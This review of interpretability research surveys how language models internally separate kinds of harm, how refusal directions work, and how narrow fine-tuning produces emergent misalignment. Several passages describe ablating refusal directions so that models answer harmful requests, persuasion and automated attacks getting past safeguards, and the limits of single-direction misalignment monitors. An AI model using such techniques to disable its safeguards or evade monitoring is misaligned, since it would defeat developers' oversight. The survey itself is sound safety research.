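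Viruses offer a cleaner test because biologists already classify them in a hierarchy. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models on protein sequences instead of text. Their narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, and their widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives. In models with 650 million parameters, the widest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but raised the loss on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much. Performance on other proteins hardly changed under the widest filter.

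The narrower filters mostly affected the virus families they removed. This is at most weak evidence that "virus" is not a single unit for these models, because they still trained on the remaining families. Performance losses were also uneven across families. In the largest model trained without any viral proteins, retroviruses (the family that includes HIV) accounted for about 78% of the loss among families with enough test data.

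### Harms without a subject of their own

All these filters target a subject, but some harms, such as toxicity, aren't tied to one. O'Brien and colleagues note that filtering toxic text has not given models the same lasting protection. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as being rude or complying with any request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds filtering more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Rathi and Radford point out that training data without toxic text still contains the words that toxic text uses, in other contexts.

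Hacking is a harder case because it shares its subject matter with defence. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists separating offensive hacking from defensive cybersecurity as an open question for data filtering. A token filter could remove the lines of a report that explain how an attack works, but a defender needs those lines to fix the flaw.

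## How language models group kinds of harm internally

A model's activations may group harms in ways that no policy writer chose. To look for these groupings, researchers usually average the activations for a set of harmful prompts and subtract the average for a set of harmless ones. Doing this separately for fraud, violence and other harms gives a direction for each. Researchers usually compare these directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that point the same way, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposites. But a direction captures every systematic difference between the two sets of prompts, including differences in length and vocabulary unrelated to harm.

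### Recognising harm and refusing it

Chat models refuse most harmful requests, so a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones might represent only the decision to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which ends with a few fixed tokens that the chat software adds. Models refuse harmful requests much less often without those tokens, which suggests that the decision to refuse forms there.

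Harmful requests that the model answered had activations close to those of other harmful requests at the end of the request, but closer to those of other answered requests at the end of the prompt. Similarly, harmless requests that the model refused were close to other harmless requests at first and to other refused requests later. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction is only about 0.1. *HARC* (2026) reports the same structure in five model families, although the two directions are close together in the middle layers and farthest apart in the late ones.

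Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the activations for a harmless request makes the model refuse, so refusals alone can't show that the two directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a request to make a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly", which is correct, to "No". The refusal direction therefore pushes the model towards "No" whichever answer is right. In an online discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers accepted that the refusal direction may trigger words of refusal without a real decision to decline.

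Some attacks suppress the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal in place, so distinguishing the two helps detect attacks. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness signal in Qwen2. It correctly identified 75% of the harmful requests that had got past the model through persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

The researchers also found that harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that refusal directions also vary, and are less similar across categories than within one. If harmfulness directions vary more, they are better evidence of how a model itself divides harm into kinds.

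### Fifty-five probes and one main direction

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) looked for divisions between kinds of harm using CatQA, a set of harmful questions in 11 categories, each with five subcategories. They trained one linear probe for each of the 55 subcategories on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. Each probe learned to separate ten harmful questions from ten harmless instructions, which were the same for every probe. The probes were right about 90% of the time on examples held back from training.

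Each probe has a direction, so the result is 55 vectors. The researchers broke these down with singular value decomposition, which finds the perpendicular components that best account for a set of vectors and lists them in order of importance. The share of the vectors' total squared length, or energy, in the first m components is

(σ₁² + … + σₘ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²)

where the σ's are the sizes of the components. In every layer except the second-to-last, the first component alone held at least 95% of the energy. Shah and colleagues conclude that the directions for harm form a space with very few dimensions.

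However, vectors can pass this test and still all be different. Suppose each of 55 vectors is the sum of a shared part of length 5 and a specific part of length 1, which is perpendicular to the shared part and to every other specific part. Each vector has a squared length of 25 + 1 = 26, so the total energy is 55 × 26 = 1,430. The first component holds 55 × 25 + 1 = 1,376, or 96%, and the other 54 hold 1 each.

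By the 95% standard, this invented set has one dimension, although each vector has a part that no other vector shares. Subtracting the average vector from each would remove the common part, and reaching 95% would then take 52 components. A high share in the first component therefore shows that the common part is large, but does not rule out important specific parts.

The component that the probes share may also represent something other than harm. Every probe compared its harmful questions with the same ten harmless instructions from Alpaca, a general-purpose dataset. Any typical difference between CatQA questions and those ten instructions, such as phrasing, could therefore contribute to all 55 probes. Ten of the subcategories are about political campaigning or personal finance, including tax planning and lobbying. If the vectors are of similar length, those ten account for 18% of the total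 energy, so a component that captures 95% of the total must capture most of theirs. Harmfulness is unlikely to be the main thing that questions about tax planning share with questions about racial hatred and ransomware.

The words that activate the probes suggest the same. Shah and colleagues list the ten highest-scoring words for several probes. The list for weapons at one layer and the list for data theft at another share nine of their ten words, including "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "the".

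Another of their experiments is evidence against each kind of harm having a single direction. They removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what remained. Average accuracy fell only from about 90% to 87%, so most of the information that separated the two sets of prompts was still present in other directions. But each probe had to separate only 20 prompts and could use thousands of numbers per activation, so many unrelated directions could probably have separated them.

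Shah and colleagues also sorted the 55 vectors into clusters and compared these with CatQA's 11 categories using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. The index averaged 0.0003 across layers, with a maximum of 0.072. The probes therefore did not support CatQA's categories, although ten questions per subcategory may be too few to measure accurately the part of each vector that is specific to its subcategory.

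The main direction is still useful in practice for some models. Steering Llama away from it cut the success rate of one type of automated attack from 94% to 50%. In Qwen2-7B, the same attack succeeded every time with or without steering.

### Harmful prompts with matched harmless ones

A better comparison uses harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, wrote pairs of prompts that match in topic and sentence form. In one pair, the harmful prompt asks for a plan to grow illegal cannabis in a hidden indoor operation, and the harmless prompt asks for the same plan for heirloom tomatoes. Subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's removes much of the effect of phrasing.

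They made 100 pairs for each of CatQA's 11 categories and another 100 from all the categories together. They then computed a harm vector for each category and a general harm vector from the mixed set, in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. To isolate what is particular to a category, they subtracted the part of its vector that lies along the general one:

r_c = v_c − (v_c · ĝ) ĝ

Here v_c is the vector for category c, ĝ is the general vector scaled to length 1, and r_c is the category residual. For example, if v_c = (4, 3) and ĝ = (1, 0), their dot product is 4, so r_c = (4, 3) − (4, 0) = (0, 3), which is at right angles to the general direction.

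Park and colleagues added each category's residual to harmless requests to test whether a model's judgment of harmfulness depends on anything besides general harm. They measured that judgment with the "Certainly" or "No" question that Zhao and colleagues had used. The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence had the largest effects in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violations had smaller effects. The other five, which include malware and fraud, had little or no effect.

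The models agreed closely on this order. The table gives rank correlations across the 11 categories, where 1 means an identical order.

| Models compared | Effect on judgements of harm | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma and Llama | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Gemma and Qwen | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Llama and Qwen | 0.89 | 0.59 |

The effects on refusals were less consistent across models, and a residual can make a model judge many more requests harmful without making it refuse many of them. In Qwen, the residual for hate, harassment and violence raised the share of harmless requests judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1% of the requests. The residual for illegal activity raised that share by only 5.1 points but made the model refuse 7.1% of the requests.

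Park and colleagues also added residuals at one layer, where the residuals are at right angles to the general harm direction. Most of them moved the activations in later layers towards that direction more than random vectors did. A direction that is separate from general harm in one layer can therefore contribute to it in a later one, so analysing a single layer may make two kinds of harm look more independent than they are.

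Compared with Shah and colleagues' probes, this is better evidence that models represent something particular to each kind of harm, and the order of the categories stayed the same when the model changed. It is weaker evidence that CatQA's categories are the right ones. The category "hate, harassment and violence" combines religious intolerance, cyberbullying and terrorism, and Park and colleagues did not test whether each of these has a similar residual. They also did not regroup the 55 subcategories into 11 arbitrary groups for comparison. An arbitrary group would also have a residual, and some of those residuals might make harmless requests look harmful.

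A weak residual is also hard to interpret. The malware residual may have had little effect because the general vector already contains what makes malware harmful. Many of CatQA's categories involve crime or deception, so the "general" vector may mostly represent those and leave hate and sexual content as exceptions. A taxonomy with more categories for hate speech could have produced a different general vector and a different order.

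Park and colleagues acknowledge that they studied three models of similar size, one taxonomy and one token position. They detected refusals by searching for fixed phrases such as "I cannot", which can miss refusals worded differently. They also kept only pairs where the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one, so the vectors may partly represent the decision to refuse. They reduced that risk by reading activations at the end of the request, where Zhao and colleagues had found that models represent harmfulness.

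### Categories that show up in the first layer

Researchers can also train a classifier to read specific categories from a model's activations. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, did this for ten categories from AEGIS2.0, with 10,583 prompts for training and 982 for testing. All the prompts were harmful, so the classifier had to separate one kind of harm from another.

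The classifier had an average AUROC of 0.937 using activations from one of the later layers of Qwen2.5-7B. It did best on hate (0.972) and worst on harassment (0.889), two subjects that several taxonomies merge. With shuffled labels, the average fell to 0.497, about chance.

But activations from the first layer already gave 0.903. At that stage the model has done little more than look up the words and combine them once, so most of the classifier's success probably comes from vocabulary, such as the names of drugs or guns in prompts about them. Since a classifier takes its categories from its labels, the result shows that the activations contain enough information to distinguish those categories, but not that the model groups harms the same way.

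In *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, Maruyama and Pace test more strictly how much comes from vocabulary. They followed the directions for seven kinds of harm through 39 saved versions of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, from the start of training to the finished chatbot. They computed each direction by comparing harmful prompts with instructions from Alpaca. Even near the start, when the model had learned almost nothing, the directions separated harmful prompts from harmless ones very well.

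When a language model rewrote the test prompts in different words, some of the early scores fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8, though the scores for violence and privacy stayed high. A fairer test used harmless prompts made by replacing the harmful content in harmful prompts while keeping their structure. On this test, the directions from the untrained model scored close to chance, and the scores rose as training went on. High scores from easy comparisons are therefore poor evidence that a model has learned a concept of harm.

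The seven directions never merged into one. The directions for violence, non-violent crime, financial crime, and drugs and weapons stayed close together throughout training. The privacy direction stayed apart from them, with hate speech and discrimination in between. Part of this pattern was present before training began, so that part must come from the words and structure of the prompts. The pattern changed most in the first 100,000 steps of training and then settled.

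Researchers can get different directions from the same model depending on how they compute them. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that a single direction can separate harmful from harmless prompts in 12 models, and that 100 labelled examples of each are enough to find it. But the direction computed from the last token was nearly at right angles to the one computed from the largest values across all tokens in the same layer, and removing the first left the second almost intact. If two methods can produce nearly unrelated directions for the same harm, a low similarity between the directions for two different harms is hard to interpret unless researchers also measure how similar two directions for one harm would be.

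### Harmful words and unsafe actions

Jiao and Anderson (2026) included that control in *Agent Safety From Within*. They compared two ways an AI agent (a model that uses software tools) can do harm. The first is harmful content, which is visible in the text of a request or action. The second is unsafe tool use, where an action is harmful only because of its context, such as paying an invoice that the user had asked the agent only to check.

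The comparison for unsafe tool use paired records that were identical, including every message and the final action, except that one left out information from the description of the tool the agent used. The comparison for harmful content paired records with the same scenario and tools, where one contained harmful content and the other was safe.

The directions for the two kinds of harm had a cosine similarity near zero in most layers of a Qwen and a Llama model. To check whether this was noise, Jiao and Anderson split the pairs for each kind in half and computed a direction from each half. Directions for the same kind had similarities of up to 0.81 in Qwen and 0.87 in Llama, so the difference between the two kinds was much larger than the measurement error. Each direction was also worse at ranking pairs of the other kind than pairs of its own, and the pattern held when both kinds came from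 a single benchmark.

Jiao and Anderson found a division between harm that a reader can see in the words and harm that depends on how an action fits its context, rather than between subjects such as fraud and violence. Most taxonomies of harmful content don't make this distinction. The verdicts of three guard models on unsafe tool use were no better than chance, but a direction for unsafe tool use in the same models' activations ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly. A guard model's verdicts may therefore not reflect a distinction that is present in its activations.

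### When training on one harm spreads to others

All these experiments measure or steer a finished model. Another approach is to train a model on one narrow harm and see what else changes. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models to write code with hidden security flaws, and the models also began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Researchers have since produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and tips for dangerous sports.

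If a model stored bad medical advice as a separate unit, training on it should change only medical answers. A model can learn that narrow behaviour, as Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, but it needs extra pressure. The researchers added a penalty to the training loss:

loss = loss on the harmful examples + β × KL

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence here measures how far the model's predicted probabilities on other subjects have moved from the original model's. The constant β sets how strongly this change is penalized. Without the penalty, training leads to general misalignment.

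Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution was the more efficient and stable of the two. It reached a lower loss on the harmful examples, and its performance fell less when the researchers disturbed what the model had learned. It also had more influence on the model's predictions for text like the original training data. Training favours the general solution for these reasons, even though the training examples cover only one subject.

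A model trained on bad medical advice can predict that advice better by becoming generally misaligned than by becoming misaligned only on medical questions. One possible explanation is that the narrow solution has to recognise medical questions first, and the training loss, −log p for an expected answer with probability p, is very high when it fails to. Suppose a generally misaligned model always gives the expected answer a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69. A narrowly misaligned model gives it 0.6 in nine cases out of ten but fails to recognise the tenth as medical and gives it 0.01. Its average probability is higher, at 0.54, but so is its average loss, at 0.92. This explanation is speculative, because models usually recognise medical questions easily.

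In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a less harmful solution without using a penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice several times, each time varying the learning rate (which controls the size of each training step) in a different pattern. None of the resulting models behaved much better than the others at a similar or lower training loss. This result fits Soligo and colleagues' account, although all the runs may have ended at much the same solution.

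### Whether the model learns a persona

Researchers at OpenAI explained the spread of misalignment from narrow training in terms of character. Using a sparse autoencoder to compare a model's activations before and after the training, they found latents for a "misaligned persona". Strengthening or weakening these latents changed how misaligned the model was. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a latent for a "toxic persona" was the best predictor of emergent misalignment. If this account is right, the training affects a unit much broader than any category in a taxonomy, and that unit is defined by who seems to be speaking rather than by subject.

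Soligo and colleagues likewise found that models trained on different harmful datasets developed the same direction for general misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that this always happens. They computed misalignment directions for models trained on more varied data, including a dataset of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some of the datasets as programming tasks without changing their content.

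| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

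The similarities between directions depend more on the format of the data than on the kind of harm. The directions for bad medical advice and a liking for bad music are close because both datasets consist of ordinary conversation, even though only the medical advice can injure people. Misalignment also spread about half as much, on average, in the code versions of the datasets.

Removing a misalignment direction found in one format can even increase misalignment in another. Olmo trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction cut the rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. A monitor built on a single misalignment direction could therefore miss misalignment that came from different training data.

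Li and colleagues propose that the effect spreads by similarity. Before any harmful training, they measured how far the activation for each of 822 test prompts was from the average activation for the training prompts. After training, another language model rated answers as more evil when the prompts had been closer to the training data. The average correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The correlation would probably be weaker for individual prompts, because the researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20.

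They argue that a change of persona would not produce such a pattern. When they instructed four models to be evil, the average correlation was −0.08, compared with −0.75 after training on insecure code. However, the correlation varied widely between models, from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma. A persona learned through training might also appear most strongly on prompts that resemble the training data. The results are therefore stronger evidence against a uniform change of persona than against the persona account in general.

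Unlearning also did the most damage to the subjects closest to its target. If harmful training spreads this way too, its effects will fade gradually with distance rather than stop at the edge of a category. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that misalignment varied across questions, and that activations from before the harmful training explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores.

### How fragile the effect is

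Rao and colleagues questioned how robust emergent misalignment is. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, which made it misaligned, as in earlier studies. Training it on just 40 examples of safe advice seemed to reverse the effect, and the model then stayed well behaved even when they trained it on the risky advice again.

That apparent resistance arose largely because the safe answers in their data were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers made the lengths similar, the model could become misaligned again. They also failed to find a reliable internal sign of the change. An earlier study had linked the start of misalignment to a sudden turn in the direction of training, but in the researchers' own runs such turns did not coincide with changes in behaviour.

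Rao and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment exists but that published demonstrations may overstate its robustness. Their evidence comes from one model and mainly one dataset, so it can't show how often other results depend on details like answer length. Still, their results and the effect of format that Li and colleagues found make emergent misalignment a poor tool for measuring how models divide up harm. A researcher who trained a model on fraud and saw more misalignment on violence than on privacy would have to rule out differences in length and format before concluding that the model groups fraud with violence.

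The effect also does not extend strongly to harmful requests, although a general category of harm would include them. On StrongREJECT, a standard test of whether models comply with such requests, Rao and colleagues' misaligned models responded much as before, even though they gave harmful answers to innocent questions. Training a model to give bad advice therefore seems to change something different from training it to help with crimes, although a safety policy might call both "harmful".

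## Whether refusal is one mechanism or several

A model can represent fraud and violence differently and still use the same mechanism to refuse both. If so, a developer who makes the model stricter about fraud will make it stricter about everything else too, however finely the policy divides harm. If each kind of refusal has its own mechanism, the developer can adjust them separately.

### From one direction to cones of directions

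In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in the activations of chat models controls refusal. They computed it as the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them answer harmful ones, with little effect on most other abilities.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested whether that direction is the only one. Instead of taking averages, they searched models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families for any direction with the same effects on refusal. They found whole cones of them. A cone contains every direction of the form

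r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero

where the b's are at right angles to one another. If b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), for example, the cone includes (0.6, 0.8) but not (−1, 0). Every model had cones of up to five dimensions, although more of the directions in a cone had weak effects as its dimensions increased.

Directions at right angles in one layer can affect one another in later layers, as Park and colleagues' category residuals showed. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one refusal direction could weaken another in this way. They therefore counted two directions as independent only if removing either one left the other's strength unchanged at every layer. Several directions passed this test, and removing them together had a larger effect than removing one.

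These results are strong evidence against a single refusal direction, but they don't show that fraud and violence have separate mechanisms. The search did not match directions to kinds of harm. It also used the same target answers for every direction, which Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge may have kept it from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues looked for a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Some kinds concern safety, such as refusing to help with a crime. Others have nothing to do with harm, such as declining to transcribe a recording the model can't hear, to describe a childhood it never had, or to answer a question that leaves out essential details.

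For each kind, the researchers compared 32 prompts that call for a refusal with 32 harmless ones. The cosine similarities between the resulting directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, but some pairs in Gemma were much more or less similar.

| Kinds of refusal compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Crime and hate speech | 0.92 |
| Crime and unqualified professional advice | 0.80 |
| Crime and requests beyond the model's abilities | 0.48 |
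| Crime and incomplete requests | 0.40 |
| General safety and incomplete requests | 0.13 |

The directions clustered best into two groups. One contains the safety refusals, including those for hate speech, crime and unqualified advice, and the other contains refusals that amount to "I can't do that" or "I don't understand". The best-supported division is therefore between reasons for refusing, and it is far coarser than a harm taxonomy.

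The small samples don't seriously affect these comparisons, because directions computed from different sets of 32 prompts of the same kind usually had similarities above 0.95. Differences in topic can't fully explain the results, since all 11 kinds include prompts on topics such as politics and law.

The shared harmless prompts matter more. Ten of the 11 directions use harmless prompts from one dataset, WildGuardMix, which gives them a common starting point. Suppose the average activations for crime requests, incomplete requests and harmless requests are equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle. The two refusal directions both start at the harmless corner, so the angle between them is 60 degrees and their cosine similarity is 0.5. The typical values of 0.4 to 0.6 are therefore about what we would expect if two kinds of refusal were no more alike than either is to harmless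 requests. The similarity of 0.92 between the crime and hate speech directions is too high to arise this way.

The source of the other prompts also affects the results. The researchers computed one general safety direction from WildGuardMix and another from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model shouldn't simply fulfil. The two directions have a similarity of only 0.66, which is lower than the similarity between the crime and hate speech directions, both from SORRY-Bench. CoCoNot's safety direction also has an average similarity of 0.64 to the four non-safety directions from CoCoNot, while WildGuardMix's averages only 0.24. A likely reason is that every CoCoNot direction includes the difference in style between CoCoNot and WildGuardMix prompts.

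### Strengthening one kind of refusal

The researchers then steered each model along each of the 11 directions and tested it on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. At the highest strength, Gemma refused almost everything, whichever direction they used. They describe steering as a single control knob for refusal, but differences between directions can't show up when a model refuses everything, so the lower strengths are more informative. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that Gemma refused.

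| Direction strengthened | Strength 10 | 30 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 22% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Hate speech | 22% | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| Unqualified advice | 29% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 22% | 38% | 69% | 96% |
| Incomplete requests | 20% | 38% | 47% | 88% |

At strength 10, Gemma already refused between 89% and 97% of the harmful prompts, depending on the direction, so further strengthening mostly made it refuse more harmless ones. Raising the crime direction from 10 to 30 made the model refuse 3 more harmful prompts and 44 more harmless ones. If harmful and harmless requests were equally common, this would be worthwhile only if missing a harmful request were at least about 15 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. If only 1 request in 100 were harmful, it would have to be about 1,450 times as bad. The model should refuse harmless requests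 less often in ordinary use, because the researchers chose half the harmless prompts from those that a model had wrongly refused.

A developer who wants stricter refusals for crime would therefore also get more refusals of harmless requests. The results are not broken down by subject, so they don't show which harmless requests would be refused first. Strengthening the crime direction might affect questions about locks and burglar alarms well before questions about cooking.

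The choice of direction did change how Gemma explained its refusals. When the researchers strengthened the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, Gemma gave its limits as an AI as the reason in all its refusals of 25 harmful prompts. When they strengthened the general safety direction, it always gave safety or ethics as the reason. The effect was weaker in Llama and Qwen, where safety was the most common reason with either direction.

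### Removing the safety direction

Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction and measured how many prompts of each kind the models still refused. If every refusal depended on that direction, the models would no longer refuse any of them.

| Kind of request | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| Hate speech | 0% | 2% | 11% |
| Safety requests from CoCoNot | 15% | 43% | 17% |
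| Treating the model as a person | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 45% | 38% | 28% |
| Impossible to answer definitely | 45% | 49% | 28% |
| Incomplete | 34% | 11% | 15% |

Most non-safety kinds of request still had refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50%, so those refusals must depend partly on something other than the safety direction. They also depend partly on the safety direction, because Gemma, which had refused all these prompts before the intervention, stopped refusing more than half of the non-safety ones. The division between safety and non-safety refusals is less clear in Llama, which still refused 43% of CoCoNot's safety requests but only 11% of the incomplete ones. Each figure comes from 47 prompts selected because Gemma refused them, and Llama and Qwen may not have refused them all to begin with.

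The effect of removing a direction also varies more than the similarity between directions suggests. The researchers built five directions for Qwen, each from a different random mix of the 11 kinds. Removing one changed between 17% and 64% of the model's refusals, depending on the direction.

### A shared core of latents

Joad and colleagues looked for an explanation using sparse autoencoders. They scored each latent by how much more often it was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. A latent active on 28 of 32 refused prompts and 4 of 32 answered ones, for example, would score 0.875 − 0.125 = 0.75. Steering Gemma with the ten highest-scoring latents for each kind again raised its refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts.

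One proposal is that all kinds of refusal share a core set of latents, while more specialised latents shape the wording. The core includes latents for prohibited content and disinformation, and the specialised ones include latents for anonymous threats, stock tips and requests to draw a picture. This would explain why different directions have similar effects on whether a model refuses but different effects on how it refuses.

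Their main evidence for the core is that almost 900 of the top 1,000 latents for each kind were the same for all 11 kinds. This overlap may be misleading. In a Gemma autoencoder of the same size, only about 91 latents are active at a time, so fewer than 1,000 may have had a positive score. Latents tied at zero would then fill the rest of each list, and these could easily be the same in every list.

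Some shared latents also seem to have several meanings. A language model labelled one of them as requests for harmful public messages when given examples from all the datasets, but as requests for unsupported media when given examples from CoCoNot alone. The researchers also did not test whether strengthening the specialised latents alone would change the wording while leaving the refusal rate the same.

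### Changing the wording without changing the decision

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, studied the wording of Gemma-2-9B's responses to prompts it already refuses. For example, the model declines to reveal its hidden instructions, usually by describing itself as a language model. When the researchers added the direction for harmful requests, the model still refused more than 80% of the time, but now on the grounds that revealing them could harm someone.

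Safety-related words and phrases rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.1 to 2.2 for random directions of the same size. Part of the rise comes from stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", which the count includes. The reverse experiment, which added the direction for questions about the model itself to harmful requests, had a much smaller effect, raising the matching vocabulary from 0.2 to 2.8 per 100 tokens.

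Khindkar and Povarova also removed groups of latents, with results that are hard to reconcile with a single core:

| Latents removed | Harmful requests refused | Requests for instructions refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 250 most associated with harmful requests | 55% | 100% |
| 250 most associated with requests about the model | 95% | 35% |

If the same latents drove both kinds of refusal, each removal should have lowered both rates. However, the test used only 20 prompts of each kind, and in many cases where the model stopped refusing prompts about instructions, it gave an evasive reply instead of disclosing them.

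In a later layer, removing the harm latents weakened both kinds of refusal. Khindkar and Povarova argue from the differences between layers that the model has two separate refusal circuits. But the later overlap could also arise if two separate detectors fed one shared stage that produces the refusal.

Other studies also fit this combination of separate detectors and a shared stage. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* describes an "infectious disease" latent in Gemma-2-2B. Strengthening it made the model refuse a laboratory question it had previously answered, and the refusal was about infectious disease. *What Drives Representation Steering?* reports that different methods of steering refusal use interchangeable circuits when applied at the same layer.

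### What the decision to refuse depends on

A shared stage could take account of many differences between harms or reduce them all to one signal. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested this with pairs of similar requests that call for opposite moral judgements. The experiment copies part of the activations from one request to the other and measures how far the model's refusal signal moves:

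R(k) = change from copying k moral directions / change from copying everything

The moral directions come from comparing morally loaded text, such as stories about right and wrong, with neutral text. Reblitz-Richardson calculated the same ratio for the model's moral judgement of the request. The table gives the results for OLMo-3-7B.

| Moral directions copied | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
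| Effect on moral judgement | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Effect on refusal | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

In OLMo, copying a single direction for harm gave a refusal effect of 0.33, so the additional moral information contributed to the model's judgement but not to its refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B, moral directions had an effect of 0.85 on refusal and 0.79 on judgement, while the harm direction alone gave only 0.59. Refusal in Llama therefore seems to depend on much broader moral content. Qwen2.5-7B fell in between, but there were too few pairs to draw a firm conclusion. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B resembled OLMo in a comparison of directions, but the copying experiment was not run on it.

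The OLMo result is less certain than the table suggests. It comes from 42 pairs, and the confidence interval for a related comparison between judgement and refusal includes zero. OLMo also refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in one test, so the finding is mainly about an internal signal rather than what users would see.

Still, the contrast with Llama suggests that how finely refusal can distinguish harms varies between models, and developers may have a lot of influence over it. Reblitz-Richardson found that OLMo's moral directions formed during its initial training on text, but that its refusal direction had a similarity of only about 0.16 with its nearest counterpart from that stage. The later training that turned OLMo into a chatbot must therefore have created most of the refusal direction. A different set of refusal examples in that training might have produced finer or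 coarser divisions.

### Controlling one kind of refusal at a time

Developers can divide refusals more finely by training the model with refusal tokens. The model learns to begin each refusal with a special token for its category, such as violence or self-harm. Developers can then set a separate threshold for each token, for example requiring a higher probability of "violence" than of "self-harm" before the model refuses.

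In *From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control*, Alagharu, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that training Llama 3 8B in this way produced a separable direction for each category. They used these directions to steer the model towards or away from refusal, depending on whether a linear probe classified the request as harmful. Across several benchmarks, the steered model refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than the original model.

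The probe limits over-blocking much as the second stage of a two-stage guard does. The system pushes a harmless request towards refusal only if the probe misclassifies it as harmful, even if the direction itself would make the model refuse everything. Much of the reduction in over-blocking may therefore come from the probe rather than the separate directions. A developer who wanted to make a model stricter only about fraud would need a probe that detects fraud.

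Steering without such a probe can be selective for some refusals unrelated to harm. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* tested a direction for admitting ignorance.

In this 2026 paper, Qwen2.5-1.5B declined 14 of 15 questions about made-up things and none of 15 about real ones. That is a much cleaner separation than in Joad and colleagues' experiments, but the sample is tiny. A model that wrongly declined 18% of questions about real things would still have about a 5% chance of declining none of 15.

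Results are less encouraging for models that process images. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) tested a direction meant to make models decline when a picture doesn't contain the answer. The direction increased those refusals in most conditions, but it also produced generic refusals and turned some existing refusals into answers.

Another option is to avoid refusals altogether. In *A Simple Yet Effective Method for Non-Refusing Context Relevant Fine-grained Safety Steering*, Ghosh, Bhattacharjee and colleagues use a separate steering vector for each category to make answers safer while keeping them on topic. If the system steers a harmless request by mistake, the user could still get a useful answer.

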